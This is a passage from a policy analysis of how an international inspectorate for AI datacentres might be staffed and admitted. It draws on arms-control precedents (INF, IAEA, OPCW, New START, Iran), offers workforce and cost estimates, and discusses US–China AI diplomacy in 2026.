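One reason for the difference is that the number of inspecting pairs grows faster than the number of parties. If every party inspects every other, n parties form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two countries make one pair, ten make 45 and a hundred make 4,950. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who worked with the same data, add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

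International institutions also carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, though they run only 21 percent of all arrangements. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when one state accuses another. They may be right, but challenge verifications cluster in multilateral treaties, which use institutions more often anyway. The sample is also so small that if the parties had carried out two of those nine instead, the institutions' share would drop from 69 to 54 percent.

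The figures also need some caution for other reasons. The teams had only two days to do the work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties and Chennery and colleagues count 31, and neither team explains the difference, although both have the same 99 arrangements and the same percentages. A separate analysis by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), the Uppsala institute that keeps the database, also uses 31. The full database has 128 agreements. Each treaty contributes about three arrangements on average, and negotiators who send their own officers on one kind of visit will probably send them on the others, so the effective sample size is closer to 31 than to 99. The data also cover provisions as written, some of which may never have been used, such as the chemical convention's challenge inspection.

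Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral "government-to-lab" oversight and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Their data provide little evidence about government-to-lab oversight, because the treaties they cover concern states checking other states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead want a new organisation from the outset, rather than extra AI duties for the IAEA. They would model its staff and its dealings with industry on the OPCW, and its monitoring on the nuclear test ban treaty organisation, which has a network of 337 facilities.

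An agreement between only the United States and China would most likely use each country's own inspectors, as nearly all bilateral treaties have. This arrangement would become difficult when other countries join. Negotiators could prepare by writing the same training and reporting rules for both national teams, so that an international body could later take over the staff and procedures.

### Living at the factory gate

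The best-documented case of resident inspectors comes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, about thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still assembled a permitted long-range missile that looked much like the banned SS-20, so the Americans had to check what left the factory.

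The treaty's Inspection Protocol, as published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), limited a resident team to 30 members. If a departing vehicle was large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, the host had to declare what was in it. The inspectors could image the contents of a declared missile canister and, eight times a year, look inside one. Every month the team leader handed over a factual report in English and Russian, to which the host could add comments.

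The Protocol also gave inspectors diplomatic immunity and barred the host from searching their living quarters. They could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, for leisure only, with the escort's permission. Their own government paid for their food, lodging and medical care. They had to keep what they learned confidential even after they left the job.

Thirty inspectors is a lot of staff for one gate. Keeping one position occupied day and night takes about five people, so thirty can fill six positions. The inspectors were also looking for a single kind of object, which was too big to leave except by road or rail. Resident inspectors at a chip factory or a datacentre's loading dock would have a similar task.

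Inspectors who live beside a site for a long time also form personal ties with the people who work there. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the Americans at Votkinsk were mostly male military staff and contractors, while the Soviet Defence Ministry hired young women with language degrees to work with them, and some couples married. George Connell, a Marine colonel who was one of the first American site commanders, spoke warmly of the Soviet officers he worked with. Such friendships probably helped settle small disputes at the gate. They could also make an inspector slower to report a problem, which is a reason to move resident inspectors between sites.

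### The IAEA and OPCW workforces

The IAEA is much larger than the other standing inspectorate. The table uses the IAEA's yearly summaries for 2019 and 2023.

| IAEA safeguards | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 862, including consultants | 848 |
| Regular budget | €142.9 million | €162 million |
| Extra contributions | €20.2 million | €28 million |
| Verification activities in the field | 2,953 | 3,136 |
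| Days in the field | 13,140 | 14,302 |
| Facilities sending data remotely | 140 | 165 |

The number of activities in 2024 was again above 3,000, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA.

Most of these staff are not inspectors. An undated IAEA brochure gives a core group of "over 275 inspectors", about a third of the department. The others include analysts, laboratory staff and the technicians who look after cameras and seals. The brochure also says inspectors spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 51 days each. Massimo Aparo, the head of safeguards, described these as calendar days in a statement carried by Nuclear Engineering International. For the rest of the year, inspectors prepare visits, write reports, train and help to evaluate states.

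Training inspectors takes a long time. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes an introductory course of ten modules over six months. Eleven new inspectors completed it in the year to June 2025, and another eleven started in March. Of the 78 courses the IAEA ran for safeguards staff that year, 34 took place outside Vienna, mostly at nuclear facilities lent by member states. A datacentre inspectorate would likewise need governments or companies to lend it datacentres, because classroom training alone can't teach inspectors to search a live server hall.

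Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 100 inspectors at the OPCW. It planned 200 industrial inspections in each of 2024 and 2025, down from the usual 241. Its inspectors have to be ready for both routine and non-routine work, including challenge inspections and investigations of alleged chemical attacks, and the OPCW (2025) reports that 11 new inspectors had qualified for both. Inspectors also have to take a course on handling toxic chemicals. No state has requested a challenge inspection, but the OPCW keeps paying to train people for one, so a team would be available if a state did.

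The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget, to which all its members contribute. This keeps inspectors from depending on a few donors, but it makes the budget hard to increase. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* mentions a growing workload and continuing budget constraints. In World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint*, Aparo says his department's finances are more strained than ever.

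### Refusing an inspector

A state that has accepted inspections can still reject individual inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA sends the state each inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. It can also withdraw its consent later. In either case, the agency has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's governing board considers the matter.

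States may have reasons to reject an inspector other than hiding something. The inspector may have worked for a foreign intelligence service or for a competitor of the company being inspected. But the right to reject inspectors also lets a state remove the people who know its facilities best. In June 2024, the IAEA's board called on Iran to reverse its decision to bar "several experienced Agency inspectors" (IAEA, 2025). Iran could bar them while still formally accepting inspections. A bigger dispute has since overtaken this one, as all field verification in Iran stopped in February 2026, according to the IAEA (2026).

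Refusals of inspectors would do more damage to an AI inspectorate, because fewer people have the skills. Suppose an inspectorate employs 20 firmware specialists: nine Americans, four Chinese and seven from other countries (the numbers are invented). If the United States refuses the Chinese, 16 can work at American sites. If China refuses the Americans and five others from countries allied with the United States, six can work at Chinese sites. If China has 50 sites and each receives four visits a year, with one specialist on site for eight days per visit, the inspectorate would need 1,600 specialist days a year there. The six specialists could provide 900 if each worked 150 days a year in the field.

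Reports by the teams that do go would also be less convincing. A report on a Chinese datacentre by inspectors whom China had screened may not satisfy the United States, and China may likewise doubt reports on American sites. Inspectors would also have a reason to be cautious, because anyone who writes a critical report risks losing access to a country, and perhaps a career.

To allow for refusals, the missile treaty let each side list up to 200 inspectors for at most 30 places at the factory gates. The other side had 20 days to strike a name off the list. All the inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them, so nobody expected them to be neutral, and the host couldn't change the team's nationality by refusing some of them.

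The Chemical Weapons Convention has a useful rule for an international body. A state has 30 days to reject a name on the list of proposed inspectors, but it can't remove anyone from an inspection team once it has received notice of the inspection. An AI agreement could add a limit on how many names a state may refuse without giving reasons, for example one in ten, and require the inspectorate to publish how many such refusals each state has made. It could also forbid states to refuse all inspectors of a particular nationality.

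### The skills a team needs

Model researchers would have surprisingly little to do on most visits. The work of checking chips, cables and records calls for other people.

| Task | Suitable background |
|---|---|
| Compare the building, power supply and cooling with the declaration | Electrical or mechanical engineer |
| Count and open servers, read repair records | Datacentre technician |
| Examine chips and seals for tampering | Hardware security engineer |
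| Check firmware and signed reports | Firmware engineer |
| Inspect network taps and link speeds | Network engineer |
| Judge whether logs match the declared jobs | Engineer who has run large training jobs |
| Trace chips through purchases and shipments | Customs or fraud investigator |
| Question staff, settle disputes about access | Experienced inspector with legal training |

A team of six can't include a separate specialist for each of the eight tasks, so some inspectors would need two skills. Some would also need to speak the host's language, because a team that depended on the operator's interpreter could not question a technician properly. The missile treaty required at least two inspectors on each team to speak it.

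Other work can stay at headquarters. Analysts there could study satellite images (the IAEA bought 1,768 in 2023), and a laboratory could take suspect chips apart. The few model researchers the inspectorate managed to hire would be most useful there, because each could advise many teams. For instance, they could help decide what kind of rerun would expose a disguised job, or whether a new training method had made the agreement's cap too high.

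### How many inspectors

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many people a datacentre inspectorate would need. A rough calculation, using only illustrative inputs, shows which assumptions matter.

Suppose there are 200 declared sites, and a team of six visits each of them four times a year for eight days, including travel:

200 sites × 4 visits × 6 people × 8 days = 38,400 person-days

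If each inspector can spend 150 days a year in the field, the inspectorate needs 38,400 / 150 = 256 inspectors.

The assumed 150 days per inspector look optimistic next to the IAEA's record of about 51. At the IAEA's rate, the same programme would need around 750 inspectors. Part of the gap may arise because IAEA inspectors also evaluate states. An AI inspectorate could leave that work to analysts, but it would have to hire them. The IAEA has roughly three safeguards staff for every inspector, and at that ratio an inspectorate with 256 inspectors would need a total staff of nearly 800.

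The length of the visit matters as much. In this example, one visit takes 48 person-days because a large datacentre has so many servers, whereas an average IAEA verification activity takes fewer than five. At a site with 100,000 chips, 80 altered chips could break the MIRI draft's cap within a year, and they might all sit in ten servers. Inspectors would have to open about 3,200 of the site's 12,500 servers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those ten. If each person can open 20 servers a day, this alone would take 160 person-days, more than three times the 48 for the whole visit. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would make the visit far shorter.

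The IAEA's spending gives a rough idea of the cost. It spent about €190 million on safeguards in 2023, including extra contributions, or about €13,300 for each day in the field. That figure covers laboratories, equipment and office staff as well as inspectors. At the same rate, 38,400 days in the field would cost about €510 million a year.

Continuous presence needs many more people per site. A week has 168 hours, so someone working 40 hours a week can cover less than a quarter of it. Covering the whole week takes 4.2 people, and holidays, illness and training raise this to about five. If inspectors kept two posts occupied at each of the 50 largest sites, they would need:

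50 sites × 2 posts × 5 people = 500 inspectors

The 150 smaller sites would still need visits, which would take another 192 inspectors under the first set of assumptions, for a total of 692. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, which is much cheaper because they don't have to be there day and night. A datacentre inspectorate could do the same if cameras and sealed instruments monitored the site at night and the residents checked every morning that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

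Hiring could take longer than negotiators expect. If the inspectorate trained people at the IAEA's recent pace of 11 per six-month course, it would need almost twelve years to reach 256. To reach that number in two years, it would have to train 64 people in each course.

### Competing with AI companies

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that senior machine learning engineers on frontier models earn $500,000 to $3 million, but they cite no source for either range. If these figures are about right, an engineer would give up at least 74% of their salary to become an inspector. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates have less of this problem because their specialists have fewer well-paid alternatives in private industry.

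The comparison overstates the problem, because most of the jobs in the skills table don't require a frontier researcher. Paying all 256 inspectors $130,000 would cost about $33 million a year, and paying them all $500,000 would cost $128 million. If only one member of each six-person team got the higher salary, the total would be about $49 million. That is $16 million more than under the ordinary pay scale, or roughly 3 percent of the €510 million budget above. Hiring hardware and security engineers for most posts is therefore the best answer to the pay gap, but only a partial one, because chip designers and cloud companies want the same engineers and may outbid the inspectorate for them too. International bodies also have common pay scales, and team members might object to a colleague earning nearly four times as much.

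Secondment, in which a government or company lends an employee and usually keeps paying them, would avoid the salary problem. The IAEA already uses a mild form of it, asking states to fund up to 20 junior technical posts under a programme launched in 2024. But UNSCOM's work in Iraq showed the danger of relying on borrowed inspectors. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, cite a study which found that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspections partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what inspectors learned about his security services against him. A company would be just as wary of an engineer who was going back to a competitor in a year. Borrowed staff would do less harm at headquarters, where they could write software or train inspectors without seeing any operator's secrets.

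Short tours would make the job more attractive to people who don't want to leave the industry for good, and keep the inspectorate's knowledge current. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so an engineer who left a laboratory seven years ago may not understand how a new cluster works. But they also blame the OPCW's limit of seven years' service for a loss of expertise. Under that limit, at least 37 of 256 inspectors would leave every year. An inspectorate that trained only 22 a year could never have more than 154 inspectors. With two-year tours, 128 would leave every year, and each would have spent a quarter of the tour on a six-month course.

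Different lengths of service for different jobs would make more sense. Inspectors who judge training logs could take a shorter course and serve two or three years. Inspectors who check buildings, seals and shipping records should stay much longer, because what they inspect changes slowly and someone who has visited a site ten times will notice changes such as a new door.

Inspectors who leave will often go to work for companies they used to inspect. Connell, the site commander at Votkinsk, later became a vice president at the defence company Raytheon, where he ran work on a programme to dismantle former Soviet weapons. Nothing suggests that this was improper, but an inspector who hopes for a job with an operator has a reason to go easy on it. A cooling-off rule would bar former inspectors from working for any operator they had inspected for, say, one year. The rule would put off applicants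 unless the inspectorate paid former inspectors during that year. With 37 people leaving annually on $130,000 each, full pay would cost about $4.8 million a year, a small part of a budget of hundreds of millions. The inspectorate would need a similar rule to keep new recruits from inspecting their former employers.

Enforcing the rule is harder, because an international body can withhold the payment but can't stop a company from hiring someone. The agreement would have to require each state to forbid its companies from doing so.

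Automation could reduce the number of people needed, and the IAEA has tried it on a large scale. Instruments at nuclear plants send their data to the agency, so inspectors don't have to travel to collect it. Software that picks out the relevant surveillance images is in use at seven facilities in Canada and saves inspectors substantial reviewing time. Yet days in the field rose by 9 percent between 2019 and 2023, while the number of facilities sending data remotely rose by 18 percent. The agency's workload also grew over those years, and without the instruments it might have needed even more field days. Still, these figures are not evidence that good monitoring equipment alone would let an AI inspectorate plan for fewer inspectors.

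Harack and colleagues propose a larger shift towards machines. Special-purpose devices in each datacentre would record the work, and a separate datacentre, checked by both sides, would test it without exposing secrets. They think this could be possible within a few years of serious effort. The inspectorate would then need fewer people to watch server halls and more who can examine the devices before and after installation. If it works, most of the 500 resident inspectors would be needed only until the devices are in place, so the inspectorate should hire them on fixed-term contracts and train the best of them to check the devices.

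## Whether states would admit inspectors

A trained and funded inspectorate can work only in countries that let it in. An inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also give a rival information it can use against the host. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider this trade-off between transparency and security the main obstacle to arms control.

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for arms races, is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting its rival inspect it. They think states seldom do this because monitoring has to meet two requirements at once. It must be likely enough to detect cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state is tempted to attack or out-arm the host. Sometimes no degree of openness satisfies both requirements, and the two sides go on arming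 although a deal would have left both better off.

### When a deal holds

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may arm in secret while state A watches. A deal saves them the cost of an arms race or a war, and A can use part of that saving to reward B for complying. If A has only its own intelligence services to rely on, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the total saving from the deal. In each period, B's secret project succeeds with probability λ, and A detects an unfinished project with probability τ. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught B cheating and ended the deal. The project costs k, and δ is a number slightly below 1 that makes future gains count a little less than present ones. The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

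In an invented example where S = 10, λ = 10 percent, G = 40, k = 1 and δ is ignored, the right side is 3. If satellites and spies have a 10 percent chance of detecting the project, the left side is 1.9, so B will cheat. If inspectors raise that chance to 50 percent, the left side rises to 5.5 and B complies.

But the inspectors may also learn where B's defences are weak. A would then expect to do better in a conflict, so it would stay in the deal only if it kept more of the saving, which leaves less to reward B. By a rough extension of the same formula, B would cheat again once S fell below about 5.5, even with the inspectors there.

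Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races that together make up almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries:

- After the Gulf War, Iraq's fear of spying, described earlier, led it to obstruct the most intrusive inspections.
- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement limited large warships, which spies could count without any inspection.
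- During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor for itself. They agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they judged the risk to be mild.

Iraq fits the theory less well than the other cases because it did have something to hide in the early years, when it was denying that it had a biological weapons programme. Fear of spying explains its later conduct better than its early conduct.

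A rival can spot a large datacentre from outside but can't tell what its chips are computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that intelligence gathering alone can't reliably verify rules on AI development, so an agreement on training would need the host's cooperation and would face the trade-off.

### How severe the trade-off is in a datacentre

Harack and colleagues argue that how severe the trade-off is depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond whether the host has complied, and how much the rival already knows. A check that revealed only whether the host had complied would pose no problem. The rival's knowledge matters because hiding a secret from inspectors protects nothing if a foreign intelligence service has already stolen it.

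A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it once, but to show that it has no secret training project, it may have to provide evidence about all its chips. Verifying a ban therefore takes more openness than verifying that a state has done something it agreed to do.

Four kinds of secret are at stake in a datacentre, and an inspector checking a cap on training compute needs surprisingly little of them.

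| Secret | Harm if it leaks | Does an inspector need to see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The thief has the finished model | No. A hash identifies the file, and any tests can run on the host's premises |
| Training methods | A rival can build the same model with fewer chips | Not to count chips, but a rerun of a declared training job needs the code |
| Customer data | Loss of privacy and business | Not to count chips, but a rerun of a chatbot's answers needs the users' requests |
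| Military work | A rival learns what the armed forces can do, and where | Not in a room with too little power to break the cap. A large cluster needs a trusted record or a look inside |

Training methods are probably the hardest of these to protect from a human inspector, because they can be easy to remember. Nobody could memorise a terabyte of weights, but an idea that halves the computing needed to train a model may be short enough to state in a sentence. That idea would help a rival as much as doubling its chips, and would cut the 29-day training run described earlier to about two weeks. An agreement should therefore have machines inspect the code wherever possible, and limit human inspectors to the chips, cables and seals.

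The neutral datacentre that Harack and colleagues propose would serve this purpose. It would work like the sealed auditing room described earlier, but serve many sites and let the inspecting side run its own secret tests. Its location would be a political problem, because the host country could seize it if the agreement broke down.

Even a simple count of chips reveals information that a state may want to hide. An accurate register would embarrass a state that has exaggerated its computing power, and Britain similarly feared that inspections would expose its weaknesses. The register would also show where the chips are. A civilian company may not mind this, but an army will, because a rival could use the addresses to plan an attack.

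Harack and colleagues suggest research into datacentres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could check and fit with instruments before the army moved them to a secret location. The army would be safer, but inspectors couldn't make surprise visits to the containers, so the agreement would depend entirely on the instruments. A simpler measure is to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, which any government could start doing now.

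Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on datacentre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. If they are right, a government that refuses inspectors in 2026 on security grounds has a reasonable case, but that case will weaken if engineers build the tools needed for verification. The five-year estimate assumes political will, so it doesn't predict when the tools will exist.

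### The argument for letting inspectors in

Supporters of inspection argue that a secret project in a rival's datacentre could be more dangerous than anything an inspector might learn. Harack and colleagues describe two ways an unchecked AI race could end in war. The race might become so expensive and threatening that a state would rather fight than continue it, or a state might attack first because it saw that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a nation close to an overwhelming surprise weapon might have reason to give it up, to avoid provoking a desperate attack.

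Iraq also supports this argument. In Coe and Vaynman's account, its obstruction meant that inspections never reassured the world that the weapons programmes had ended, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Keeping inspectors away from his security services protected Saddam Hussein from one danger, but it increased the risk of the war that ended his government. An innocent state that closed its datacentres to inspectors could face the same suspicion.

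Fear of losing the race doesn't necessarily make a deal easier, though, because it raises both the value of an agreement and the reward for cheating on it. If S and G in the example both grow tenfold, the chance of detection needed to keep B honest rises from 22 to 32 percent. So the more a government believes that the winner takes everything, the more intrusive the inspections of its rival it will need, and the more it will worry about its own secrets.

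A government that fears nobody could control the winning system has less to gain from building it in secret. If that fear halves G while S stays at its higher level, the required chance of detection drops to 10 percent, the level that satellites and spies provided in the example. Agreement on the danger of losing control may therefore help inspection more than distrust between rivals does.

The model assumes that everyone learns immediately when a secret project succeeds, but a state could keep a finished AI system to itself for months. Inspectors would then have to catch more of the cheating themselves.

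### The arguments against

Opponents' first objection is that inspectors could leak secrets. They would enter buildings that hold a country's most valuable software, and may later work for a competitor or an intelligence service. The protections in the table lower this risk, but some of them exist only as designs, and the host can't recover secrets once they leak.

A country that is ahead in AI also has more to lose, because a cap on training would slow it most and its rival could learn from inspections how it got ahead. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China by at least a year and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

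In answer to a Cold War version of this argument, Coe and Vaynman say that even leaders who want superiority should prefer a deal that preserves their advantage without the expense of a race. But the other side has to sign as well. China would have little reason to accept a cap that left it permanently a year behind, unless it expected to fall further behind without one or thought the next systems too dangerous for anyone to build.

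Opponents can also cite the dual-use problem. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian uses.

Opponents also fear that inspection would entrench the largest companies, because much of its cost doesn't depend on the size of the site. Suppose compliance costs every site $2 million a year. At the chip price used earlier, that is less than 0.1 percent of the value of the chips at a site with 100,000 of them (about $3 billion), but nearly 7 percent at a site with 1,000. An agreement with a cap of 10²⁶ operations could exempt small sites and avoid most of this problem. The objection is much stronger against the MIRI draft, which covers clusters of more than 16 H100s.

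The inspectorate might become too powerful. It would know where every large cluster is, who uses it and how well it is guarded, so a single spy inside the organisation could learn as much as spies placed in every datacentre. If it could also switch off chips, whoever controlled its governing council could threaten every member's economy. Negotiators can reduce these dangers by letting the inspectorate report violations but not punish them, and by keeping detailed records in the host country. But without the power to punish, the inspectorate would have to rely on governments for enforcement, and they may overlook a violation to save a treaty they have invested in.

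The more an agreement controls, the more of these objections apply to it. A body that counts chips at the biggest sites and publishes a short finding on each would learn few secrets and burden few small firms. It would slow the leader only if the cap itself did.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. The table combines accounts from the Associated Press (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*), Hürriyet Daily News (2026), The Indian Express (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*) and Yeni Şafak (*OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*).

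| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Accountable governments should shape the most important decisions, and this requires international cooperation |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, ways to verify what models can do, and international reporting of serious incidents |
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI | Binding international rules in place of companies' self-regulation |
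| United States (Michael Kratsios) | No global regulatory scheme; governments should build their own expertise and share best practices |
| China (Fu Cong) | Stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation |
| Britain (Ed Miliband) | A single set of global standards, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 next year |
| France (Jean-Noël Barrot) | An international framework to regulate AI |

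Some online summaries credited the company heads with proposing surprise audits of datacentres, but none of these four news reports mentions such a proposal, so the claim is unconfirmed. Amodei did ask for verification, which Borenstein and Peltz describe as checking what models can do. An evaluator could do that with a model the company provides, without any right to enter its buildings.

The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. An inspectorate with worldwide membership would require the United States to change its policy, and neither the company heads nor the other governments seem to have persuaded it to.

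China could support international AI rules without opening its datacentres to inspectors. In 2025, Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* describes it as a body that could set governance rules and boost cooperation, but doesn't mention inspectors.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

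The United States and China have made more progress with each other than in the United Nations. At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives the White House's wording. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it wouldn't reveal a forbidden training run, because each government would choose what to report.

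By mid-November, the channel still wasn't working. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides would use their next meeting to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither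 account mentions inspections, site visits or any other way to check the promise.

This promise is also among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and only somewhat more verifiable after five years of work. The weapons move around, their software is secret, and inspectors who learned how they work would also learn how to defeat them. A limit on training in large datacentres would be easier to verify, but neither government has reported discussing one.

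Cooperation on chips was worsening at the same time. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Bessent said after the summit that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The United States could offer countries access to chips in return for accepting inspectors, but it has not publicly made China that offer.

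The United States is also organising its partners. Just before the Shenzhen summit, it and nine other countries, including Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA reports that the signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. Such a group could begin tracking chips among its own members, which would give a future inspectorate some of the records it would need. China has already objected to closed groups of this kind.

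Interfax-Ukraine (2026), citing Fox News, reported that Trump repeated at the regional summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. He added that AI has some bad elements that need to be managed carefully. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

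Governments' positions on inspection can change with their domestic politics. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* finds that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's "Jane Vaynman, 'Enemies in Agreement'". Trump's Republican Party did badly in the November midterm elections, but the Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo told Global Times that this had not changed the president's basic approach to China. For now, the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, are discussing accidents and testing, and neither has publicly offered to admit the other's inspectors.

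### Losing access: New START

A government that has admitted inspectors can later stop admitting them. New START, the US–Russian treaty used earlier as a model for its 18 inspections a year, came into force in February 2011. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, though the two governments still extended the treaty for five years from February 2021, according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.

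New START's extension ran out on 5 February 2026. Inspectors had been able to visit the other side's bases for only about nine of the treaty's fifteen years. The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the visits and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming, though neither had anything to do with the treaty's limits. The yearly quota of visits could not keep inspections going, because it worked only while the host cooperated.

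Both countries could still watch each other's missile silos and submarine ports by satellite. A government that could no longer inspect a rival's datacentres would be able to monitor much less, because satellites can show the buildings but not the training runs inside.

### Losing access: Iran

Iran shows how quickly an inspectorate can lose track of what it has counted. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which sets out the sequence:

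- On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement.
- On 13 June, Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.
- On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.
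- On 9 September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared facilities.
- On 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void, on the same day as a new board resolution on its case.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The same month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In its November report, the agency asked for gradual steps that would let inspectors return.

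Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors would not reach the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). On 18 November, Grossi told the board that the agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful.

Before the attacks, the IAEA had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The agency doesn't know what has happened to this material since. It can't rule out that Iran has diverted the uranium to a weapon, though it doesn't claim that Iran has done so.

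Supporters of inspection can say that the world knew how much Iranian uranium to worry about because inspectors had measured it. Opponents can point out that the sites bombed in Iran included ones it had declared. A government deciding whether to declare its military datacentres will remember that, whether or not inspection records helped anyone choose targets.

An AI agreement could limit the damage from a break in access by requiring the inspectorate to keep copies of the chip register and job-log hashes outside the host country. When inspectors returned, they could recount the chips and ask for the data behind the old hashes. They would find it much harder to reconstruct what happened while they were away. In the 17 months between the first attacks on Iran and the November report, a site with 100,000 accelerators could have completed about 18 training runs at the cap of 10²⁶ operations.
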